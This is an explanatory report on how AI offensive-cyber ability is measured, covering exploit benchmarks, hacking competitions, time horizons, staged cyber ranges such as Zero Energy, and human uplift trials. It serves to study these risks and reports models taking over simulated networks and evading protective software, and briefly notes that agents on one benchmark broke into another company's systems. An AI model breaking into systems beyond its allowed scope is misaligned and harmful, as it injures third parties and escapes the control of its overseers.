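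Other results suggest that unfamiliar material alone isn't enough to produce a low score. Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench, which uses private programs, at the first attempt, though reverse engineering is a different skill from writing exploits. While working on the recent set, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which it can't have memorised. Memory clearly helped on at least one of the old tasks. To find out how much it helped overall, OpenAI would have to score the old flaws under the new rules, or the new flaws under the old ones.

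For some risks, it hardly matters whether a model relies on memory. Many organisations run software with flaws that the maker fixed long ago, and a model that can recall and exploit those flaws is dangerous to them. Memory matters much more for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns flaws that nobody knows about yet. The 39.0% and Sandbox Bench's 45.5% are better evidence about that threshold than the perfect score.

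The fresh tests also show a bigger improvement between models. On the original ExploitBench, Astra seemed moderately better than Sol, whose score left little room for improvement. On the recent flaws, Astra scored seven times as high. The benchmark's 300-turn limit explains part of that gap, since Sol reached 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits, but Astra's score was still more than three times as high. A saturated test can exaggerate what a model can do and also hide how quickly models are improving.

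ExploitGym is further from saturation, but its maximum achievable score is unknown. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Full solutions to most tasks therefore aren't available for a model to learn, which reduces the contamination problem. All the models in the original study together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, or 27%. Astra scored 42.4%, but OpenAI removed the time limit and used a newer version with 869 tasks. That version keeps models offline, which is sensible because OpenAI agents attempting ExploitGym had earlier broken into another company's systems.

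### Models against human competitors

Live hacking competitions partly address contamination because the organisers write new challenges and release them to everyone at once. They also show how a model compares with people. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025. Five consisted of puzzles, and in the other two, teams defended a network.

Claude did well where the challenges were easy or moderate. In PicoCTF, a competition aimed at high-school students, it solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. This was in the top 3%, although about 3,900 of the teams solved nothing. The training company HackTheBox ran a contest between AI systems and people, in which Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 30th of 161 teams. The researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

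Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest competitions. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude matched the typical entrant there but was far below the best. In an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place, then solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams.

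These placings are out of date. The Claude models of early 2025 came before the big jumps in expert-level scores, so their failure at PlaidCTF is weak evidence of what Mythos Preview or Astra can do. The Airbnb result still shows how much a ranking can depend on when it is taken, since the same model on the same challenges looked elite after an hour and unremarkable after two days. Speed matters a lot in a competition, but an attacker with weeks to spend on a target may care more about whether the model can solve the hard part at all.

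### Time horizons

Success rates have no natural unit, and they stop being informative once a test saturates. A time horizon is meant to provide a scale that continues upwards. It is the longest task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, which is not how long the model itself would work. The estimate assumes that the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and that the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each.

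To calculate a horizon, testers first give every task a length. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The testers then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* explains. AISI's trends report took its method from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI systems' ability to work alone. METR's curve has this form:

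success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b). A horizon means very little without its success rate. If b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the same model could have a horizon of 64 minutes at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%.

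The institute then fits a second curve through the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how fast they are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 each year, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. Over two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the older rate and more than nine hours at the newer one.

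Part of the revision may come from the choice of period. The trends report plotted progress from early 2023, and starting in late 2024 leaves out the slower years. The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or annual growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

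In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI had said that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law, but anyone who had used it to plan would have underestimated progress twice in six months.

The suite has too few long tasks to measure how far the models beat the trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. To fit a horizon, testers need some tasks that are long enough for the model to start failing. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that the institute couldn't calculate horizons. The published horizons of these models therefore depend partly on a limit that a real attacker wouldn't face.

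GPT-5.5's results also show that how long a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks but had little trouble with the longest tasks in the suite. So most of those failures must have been on tasks that a person could finish in less than a working day.

### What isolated tasks leave out

In an isolated task, someone else has already made several of the attacker's decisions. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and the patch, and ExploitGym gives it an input that triggers the flaw. A real attacker would also have to choose the target and judge which weakness is worth the effort. That judgement is hard to score. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided a flaw was not exploitable. The benchmark counts every such stop as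 a failure, even though giving up on a hopeless flaw saves an attacker days.

ExploitBench also ends the task early, giving full credit once the model's code runs. Lee and Brumley say they don't test whether the exploit would carry a useful payload, get past security software, maintain access to the machine, or work if the attacker didn't know exactly which version the target was running. The model also doesn't have to use that first machine to reach a second one, choose what to do there, or remember what it has already tried.

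Mistakes carry almost no penalty in these tests. A model attempting ExploitGym can get a clean copy of the target whenever it breaks the old one. In ExploitBench it can submit any number of exploits, keeps every point it has earned, and is scored on the best of three runs. On the flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, it typically succeeded in two runs out of three. A failed run against a real company might crash a server and prompt someone to investigate.

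Models can also get stuck in ways that a self-contained puzzle is unlikely to reveal. In one of the network-defence competitions that Anthropic entered, Claude could never log on to a particular server because the server showed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to everyone who connected. The animation filled Claude's working memory. The software running Claude then summarised the session so that a new copy could continue, but the new copy had no record of the attempt to log on.

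## Cyber ranges: attacks on staged networks

Forgetting is an even bigger problem for a model on a network, because attackers often get into one machine using what they found on another. A password on a web server may also work on a database several machines away, but the attacker has to notice it, keep it and work out where to use it. A cyber range tests this by giving the model a whole simulated network and one goal that takes many steps to reach.

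A model can do much worse on whole attacks than on isolated tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of its attempts at short network-attack tasks but only 27% at long scenarios. The scenarios probably contain harder steps as well as more of them, so length doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, someone who saw only the 94% figure would have badly overestimated how well Sol could run a complete attack.

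### What the designer has to decide

The biggest decision in designing a cyber range is whether to plant a way in. If the designer builds a chain of weaknesses into the network, a model that gets stuck has failed at something possible, but the model is attacking a network deliberately made breakable. If the designer secures the network and plants nothing, a success is much more convincing, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no way in.

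A designer who plants a route can also list its steps in advance and score a model by how many it completes. This separates a model that fails at the first machine from one that fails just before the end, which is useful while no model can finish. But steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of 32 steps may have done much less than half the work. Without a planted route, nobody knows the steps beforehand, so the natural score is whether the model reached the final goal by any path.

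The designer also chooses whether the model starts outside the network, with access only to the systems the company exposes to the internet, or inside it, as if someone had already broken in. An inside start is fair if the test is meant to simulate a criminal who buys stolen access or tricks an employee into giving it away.

A larger network gives the attacker more possible ways in and more dead ends. Defences can be secure settings, software that automatically blocks suspicious programs, or people who investigate warnings and cut off intruders. A tester can copy settings and software exactly for every run, but human defenders are expensive and learn from each attack.

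### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's best-known range, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model starts with access to the network and has to study it, break into machines, steal login details, move between machines and do some reverse engineering. The planted route to the data has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

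In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed runs averaged only about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

A failed run could still do harm in a real attack. Someone who gets 18 steps into a company's network may already have passwords worth selling, even without reaching the database. The step count is therefore useful to defenders, but only the three full runs are evidence that a model can complete an attack autonomously.

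GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the simulation. AISI first reported that it finished two of ten runs, and a later AISI post put the number at three, a difference that means little with so few runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The range was approaching saturation within months of the first complete run.

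Models that anyone can download trailed closed models by more on The Last Ones than on isolated puzzles. GLM-5.2 matched closed models about four months older on the puzzles, but on the range it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the larger gap as weaker evidence than the puzzle results because it has few ranges and many puzzles. It also says that the step count alone can't show why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have had the skill but lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for prediction because a person who knew the plan could help a model that had lost track of it, even without knowing how to do the step.

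### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. AISI warned against taking this as reassurance about power stations, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

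In any test that arranges its steps in a chain, a model can show its skill at a late step only if it completes all the earlier ones. One hard step near the start can therefore hide every ability that the rest of the range was meant to test. Testers could avoid this by starting some runs partway along, with the earlier steps already done.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, getting through both the office and industrial parts of the simulation in three of ten attempts. This doesn't show that the model could damage a real plant, because AISI describes both of its early ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has access. A real plant may also have physical safety devices that no computer command can switch off.

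### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It planned harder ones, including some with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has stronger protection, but nobody responds to attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range tests whether a model can find and exploit its own route through a company network whose security design has been reviewed by experts.

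*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review its architecture. The corporate, management and research parts of the company have separate systems of accounts and permissions, so an attacker who controls one system doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

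The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with the usual security-testing tools but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part, which it proves by recovering a stored form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
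|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines focused on that run, but the medians better represent a typical attempt.

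AISI was struck by how the models attacked the better-protected services: they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that this work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems, and that AISI had not seen such behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. This may be partly because the earlier ranges never required it. A planted weakness can usually be exploited with a known technique, so a model capable of original research would have had little need to do any.

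The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five hours were spent passing the test and the five months building it. Some news stories wrongly compared the two as if the model had outpaced human attackers.

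Sol almost completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. Its high score on a weak network was a poor guide to its success on a stronger one, even though the same institute built both. AISI adds that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so this result applies only to the conditions tested.

Zero Energy distinguishes the Astra models from Sol, but success rates on it no longer distinguish the Astra models from each other. They can still be compared on speed and price, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor by a factor of more than two and a half on both measures.

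### What the perfect score covers

The most important limit on the result is that an error in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services directly. AISI had meant them to break into the machines at the outer edge of the network first. The models still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considered them to be effectively starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

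The runs are good evidence that the Astra models can take over a well-secured network once they can reach its internal services, but much weaker evidence that they could have got that far from outside. The experts had reviewed a design in which the outer machines protected the inner services, and the network the models attacked had a hole in that protection. The error matters even though nobody planted it and the models had to exploit it themselves. Real networks contain mistakes too, and a range without a planted route is supposed to reward models for exploiting them. The claim about Mythos Preview in April also assumed that the attacker already had access, so the two results are comparable in this respect, and the improvement between them is real.

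Other features made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because they didn't work well with the range's layers of virtual machines. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before June, so it couldn't have memorised flaws that first became public in the autumn, but it could still have rediscovered one that the missing updates would have fixed.

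Some features made the attack harder. AISI kept the models off the internet throughout, so they couldn't look anything up or download a tool. The network had no real users to trick, no careless habits to exploit, and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could each have improved them.

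The effect of using an on-premises network is harder to assess. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins, and AISI says a network without them is unusual. A cloud service might have closed the route that the models took, or opened an easier one. Finding out would require a range that includes one.

The goal was also narrow. Recovering the administrator's password shows that a model could control the research systems, but the model didn't have to find valuable files among thousands of worthless ones or copy them out of the network. AISI says the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep access or cause damage on a live network. The test covered only OpenAI's models, with safeguards off, and didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

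All 23 successful runs were against the same network, Zero Energy. Repeating the test shows how reliably the Astra models can take over that network, but not what share of well-secured companies they could take over. Testers would need many different networks to estimate that share. AISI also can't yet measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, particularly the part of the definition about novel attacks on hardened targets. The results are better evidence for that part than what OpenAI had published when it released GPT-6 Astra. Whether they are enough depends on whether a network with a router error and some missing protections still counts as hardened. The next version of Zero Energy should help, because AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks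 that start with a foothold inside it.

### Many scenarios instead of one network

Irregular's benchmark CyScenarioBench consists of ten long scenarios, so a model's score depends less on the quirks of a single network. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company bases these scenarios on real incidents. The company works out what the attackers decided and what constrained them, then turns this into an attack tree, a diagram of the alternative routes to a goal and what each one requires. It then builds a new environment around the tree, different enough from the original incident that a model can't simply recall the answer.

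The attack tree is a compromise between planting a route through the network and planting none. The designers know that solutions exist, but the model has to choose among branches, some of which lead nowhere. Irregular can test a single task, one path through the tree, or the whole campaign. It records both how often a model fails and how it fails, for instance by taking the wrong branch, losing track of the situation, or assuming something impossible about the network. This addresses the ambiguity in The Last Ones, where two models can stall at the same step for different reasons.

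The environments also include simulated employees, some more cautious than others, who react when the model tries to deceive them. In some scenarios the model has to find login details in a recording of a meeting. Real intrusions often depend on people, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy includes any. But the simulated employees are a guess about human behaviour, and if they are too trusting, the scores will be too high. Irregular accepts that no simulation fully reproduces the human side of a real organisation. It also says its methods for tracking how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse, and that the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several AI agents working together.

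GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts, more than double Sol's 27%, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If all ten scenarios count equally, Astra succeeded about two times in three on those nine, well short of its perfect record on Zero Energy. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most, but the lower figure is still a reason not to treat the Zero Energy score as Astra's success rate against companies in general.

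Irregular keeps its scenarios private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check how realistic they are. By contrast, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China published the test networks and marking software used in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. Other researchers can repeat the results or look for mistakes in the networks, but contamination could inflate the scores of later models.

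AgentCyberRange splits an attack into two halves and scores them separately. In the first half, the model attacks 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws, which include zero-days, publicly known flaws, and flaws the researchers added. In the second, it starts from an entry point to one of eight company-like networks, with 156 internal machines in total, and tries to spread. Separate scores avoid the Cooling Tower problem because a model that can't break into a website can still be tested inside a network. But the model never has to succeed at both halves in a single run, as a real attacker starting from the internet would have to.

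The researchers tested six AI systems, each a model with its harness. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With no hints, a model receives only the address of the website or the entry point. Hints can include which web pages have flaws and the types of flaws, or a map of the network and the names of known flaws. With more detailed hints, the web score rose to 33.0% and the network score to 46.3%.

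Hints roughly doubled the web score and raised the network score by about half. Much of the difficulty on websites is evidently in finding where to attack, and Liu and colleagues report that the systems often missed hidden parts of the applications. The score without hints is the better estimate of what a model would do alone against an unfamiliar company, while the score with hints is closer to what it would do for someone who already knows the target, such as a former employee. Even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed at two thirds of the web tasks.

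The systems also found real flaws that weren't on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. All these results come from models that predate the Astra generation. They probably understate what the best models can now do on the same tasks, given how much Astra improved on Sol.

### What defenders would change

If a model can always take over a network when nobody interferes, its chance of taking over the same network when a security team is defending it is roughly the chance that the team fails to stop it in time. For the Astra models and Zero Energy, most of the uncertainty is about how likely the team is to fail, which the range wasn't built to measure.

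Two models with the same perfect range score could do very differently against a defended network, because the score doesn't capture speed. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing an attack and ending it, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish about 20% of the time. One lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish about 1% of the time. The 10% is invented, and an attacker could choose to go slowly and quietly.

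Real security teams don't always notice an intrusion. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests at two critical infrastructure organisations by human red teams, authorised testers who play the attacker. The teams came from CISA, the American government's cyber-defence agency, and gained control of the central account system at both organisations. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other's detected nothing. Two organisations are far too few to give a rate, and skilled people may be stealthier than a model. Still, adding a security team to Zero Energy would not necessarily bring the models' success rate down to almost nothing.

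KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as saying that the Zero Energy results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the agency thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable. Detection would help only companies where someone is watching and can respond within hours, including at night.

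A few published ranges include defences. CyScenarioBench has monitoring tools that respond to what the model does, although Irregular's published score is a single average that doesn't isolate their effect. Some AgentCyberRange networks have protective software, honeypots (decoy machines meant to catch intruders) or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested could often alter their attacks to get past the protective software. But the models were poor at staying unnoticed, as they triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have acted on.

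Irregular's short evasion tasks, which test whether a model can avoid security measures, suggest that the newer models may have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of its attempts and Sol in 51%, even though Astra did far better on the long scenarios. If this holds more widely, models have been improving faster on undefended ranges than against watchful defenders. However, the evasion tasks are only one small set, as Irregular has just 22 short challenges in total.

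Testers could instead penalise a model for raising alarms, without employing anyone to respond, but the penalty would be hard to set. Ending the run at the first alarm would be too strict, because real security teams receive many false alarms and ignore some of the true ones. Deducting a few points might be too lenient, since a model could lose the points and carry on. A penalty would also be less informative on a range with one planted route, where a model has no quieter path to choose, than on Zero Energy or CyScenarioBench, where it can choose between a fast, noisy approach and a slow, quieter one.

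In a range with about 20 machines, a model can examine everything, whereas in a large company it might spend days on systems that lead nowhere. But a large company also has more forgotten machines and more people who reuse passwords, so its size could just as easily help the attacker. Attacks are easier to detect in a small network without users. In a real office, an intruder's logins are mixed with those of thousands of employees, some of whom work odd hours and mistype their passwords. If testers add a security team to a range without users, almost any activity the team sees will be the attack, so it will look better at catching intruders than it would be in a real company.

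## Uplift trials: what a model adds to a human attacker

In most tests so far, including Zero Energy, the model works alone, so the results don't show how much further a person would get with its help than without it. A model might help someone finish a range that it can't finish alone, yet add nothing on a puzzle that the person could have solved with a search engine. Many of the companies' thresholds depend on this difference. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, refers to "material uplift" for someone with about an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide.

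### How a trial works

Researchers recruit novices to test whether a model will create new attackers, and professionals to test whether it will make existing attackers better. They then randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is due to chance. In a small trial, chance can still put most of the strong hackers in one group. Researchers can reduce this risk by pairing people with similar experience and randomly choosing which of the two gets the model.

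The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. Suppose that 10% of people finish a task with a search engine, 40% with last year's model and 45% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 35 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over the older model. The first figure measures how much AI has changed what people can do, while the second measures what releasing this model would add. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials, mostly outside cybersecurity. One warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline is repeatedly updated to newer models, so each increase can look small while the total becomes large.

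The tasks have to be hard enough that some people fail and easy enough that some succeed. If everyone fails, the two groups look the same however much the model helped. Participants usually have a few hours, and researchers can measure whether they finish, how many stages they complete or how long they take.

### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran while developing its Llama 3 models. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no AI model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack the volunteers completed, such as finding a flaw or exploiting it, and timed each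 phase.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. No novice finished a whole challenge, with or without the model.

Everyone worked without the model first, so practice in the first hour could have made the model look more helpful than it was. Having a random half of the volunteers start with the model would have mostly fixed this. The model could also have looked less helpful than it was, because some sessions may have run into people's meetings and some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt its long answers, wanting the observers to have the full output. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that the trial could detect only large effects,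 so their data don't justify describing the uplift as "negligible". The trial does show that an hour with Llama 3 405B wasn't enough for any of these novices to finish a challenge.

### The RAND trial

The AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. The participants were novices and more technical people, none of them expert hackers. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that made up a whole attack.

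On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates for completing whole chains were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step.

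Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they are harder to interpret. If AI helps weaker participants finish, the finishers in the two groups will differ in skill, even though participants were assigned at random.

Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The trial is therefore better evidence about models with their safeguards on than about what a criminal could do with the same models after removing the refusals.

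### How large an effect the RAND trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. RAND's trial had about 78 people in each group. If 20% of people could finish a task without AI, the models would have had to raise that to about 41% for the trial to have 80% power at the usual standard of significance. A trial of this size would miss a rise from 20% to 30%, a 50% increase in successful attackers, about seven times in ten.

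The results for novices are less certain still, because they come from fewer people. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and 20% of novices could finish the easiest chain unaided. An uplift of 18 points would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 38 points. The result wouldn't be statistically significant, because the interval includes zero, but the model could still have nearly tripled the success rate.

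"No significant uplift" means that a trial couldn't rule out zero uplift. To show little or no uplift, a trial would have to rule out anything much above zero, which takes far more people. Detecting a rise in success rate from 20% to 25% with 80% power would take about 1,100 people in each group. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, only three had more than 1,000 participants in total, and the median was 110. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should therefore pay more attention to the top of the confidence interval than to whether the interval includes zero.

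Rare successes are even harder to measure. If a model raised the success rate of 10,000 would-be criminals from 1% to 3%, 200 more would succeed. A trial with 78 people in each group would typically record one success without the model and two with it.

### A trial that found a large effect

A small trial can still detect a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One randomly chosen person in each pair could use an AI agent, and the other could use no AI. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this combination partly because it wouldn't often refuse authorised security work.

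Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same staged network, whose internal machines they couldn't reach directly from outside. Participants reported any weaknesses they could demonstrate, rather than looking for a preset flag, and experts gave each weakness 1 to 8 points for severity. People with the agent scored 66 points on average, compared with 27 for people without it, and the assisted person did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 assisted participants broke into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without AI. A gap that large in break-ins would occur by chance alone about three times in a thousand.

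The agent seems to have helped people more with getting inside than with going further once there. The three unassisted people who got inside found weaknesses on an average of eight machines, and the 13 assisted people who got inside averaged slightly fewer. But those three were probably unusually skilled, so the agent might still have helped them. Someone working without AI got the trial's highest score, 158.

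Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone on the same network. It scored 76 points, more than the average assisted person, but never got a foothold on an internal machine, whereas most of the assisted people did. People stepped in 1,131 times, or about seven times per person per hour, most often to tell the agent what to do next. The agent ran alone only once and might have got inside on a second try, and a stronger model might not have needed the help.

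Using the agent also made participants more likely to attack or scan machines outside the authorised scope. Fifteen of the 20 assisted participants did so, compared with two of the 20 without AI. This is a concern for companies that hire testers who use AI agents, but not for criminals, who have no authorised scope.

The tools may largely explain why this result differs from RAND's. RAND's participants used chatbots, whereas Yu and colleagues gave people an agent that could run the attack itself. The participants and networks also differed, so we can't tell from these two trials how much of the gap came from the agent.

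### Why there are so few trials

Few trials of this kind have been published for offensive cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a tally covering seven AI developers, lists only one trial, by Anthropic, on biological weapons. It evidently omits Meta's 2024 trial.

Repeating a trial for a new model means recruiting new people, whereas testers can rerun a benchmark whenever they like. For commercial or security reasons, researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Developers' reports can also leave out basic details. One interviewee said it was often hard to tell from them whether participants had a day or a week.

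Other studies of people hacking with AI are weaker evidence of uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) focuses on one novice, who was also one of the researchers. She had a background in systems engineering but none in hacking, and solved four of five challenges with an AI toolkit. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded how entrants in a 24-hour contest worked with an AI assistant. Entrants weren't randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

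In a three-day contest, the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89 times, and shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Less-skilled teams had weaker results with AI, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), whereas novices may gain the most, based on RAND's estimates. But the teams weren't randomly assigned, so those that used AI agents may have differed from the others in skill, money or enthusiasm.

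### How trials can mislead

By the time RAND published its results, they badly understated what available AI tools could do. A follow-up published four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code running two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours, and almost none of them finished the harder challenges.

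The follow-up also has a weakness, because no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could do the same. That is plausible, but the researchers also had to work around frozen processes, and a novice might not notice that anything was wrong. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on progress that a different model had left on the target.

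A model can also change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was planning a cybersecurity study when a public model began refusing more requests than before. If that happens halfway through a trial, the early and late participants are in effect using different tools. Researchers can avoid this if the developer agrees to keep one version available until the trial ends.

Participants who are new to AI tend to make a model look less useful than it is. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to show little uplift at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Training people beforehand helps, but a few hours can't replace months of practice. The effect of short sessions is less predictable, because with three weeks instead of eight hours, someone with a model could recover from more dead ends, but someone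 without one could also learn the missing skill from a book.

If people in the comparison group cheat by using a model, the measured uplift will be too small. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where patients usually can't get the drug being tested, because anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds. Yu and colleagues recorded the screens of the machines people attacked from, which makes cheating easier to detect. Expectations can make the measured uplift too large, because participants know whether they have the model. Those who have it may try harder, and those who don't may give up sooner.

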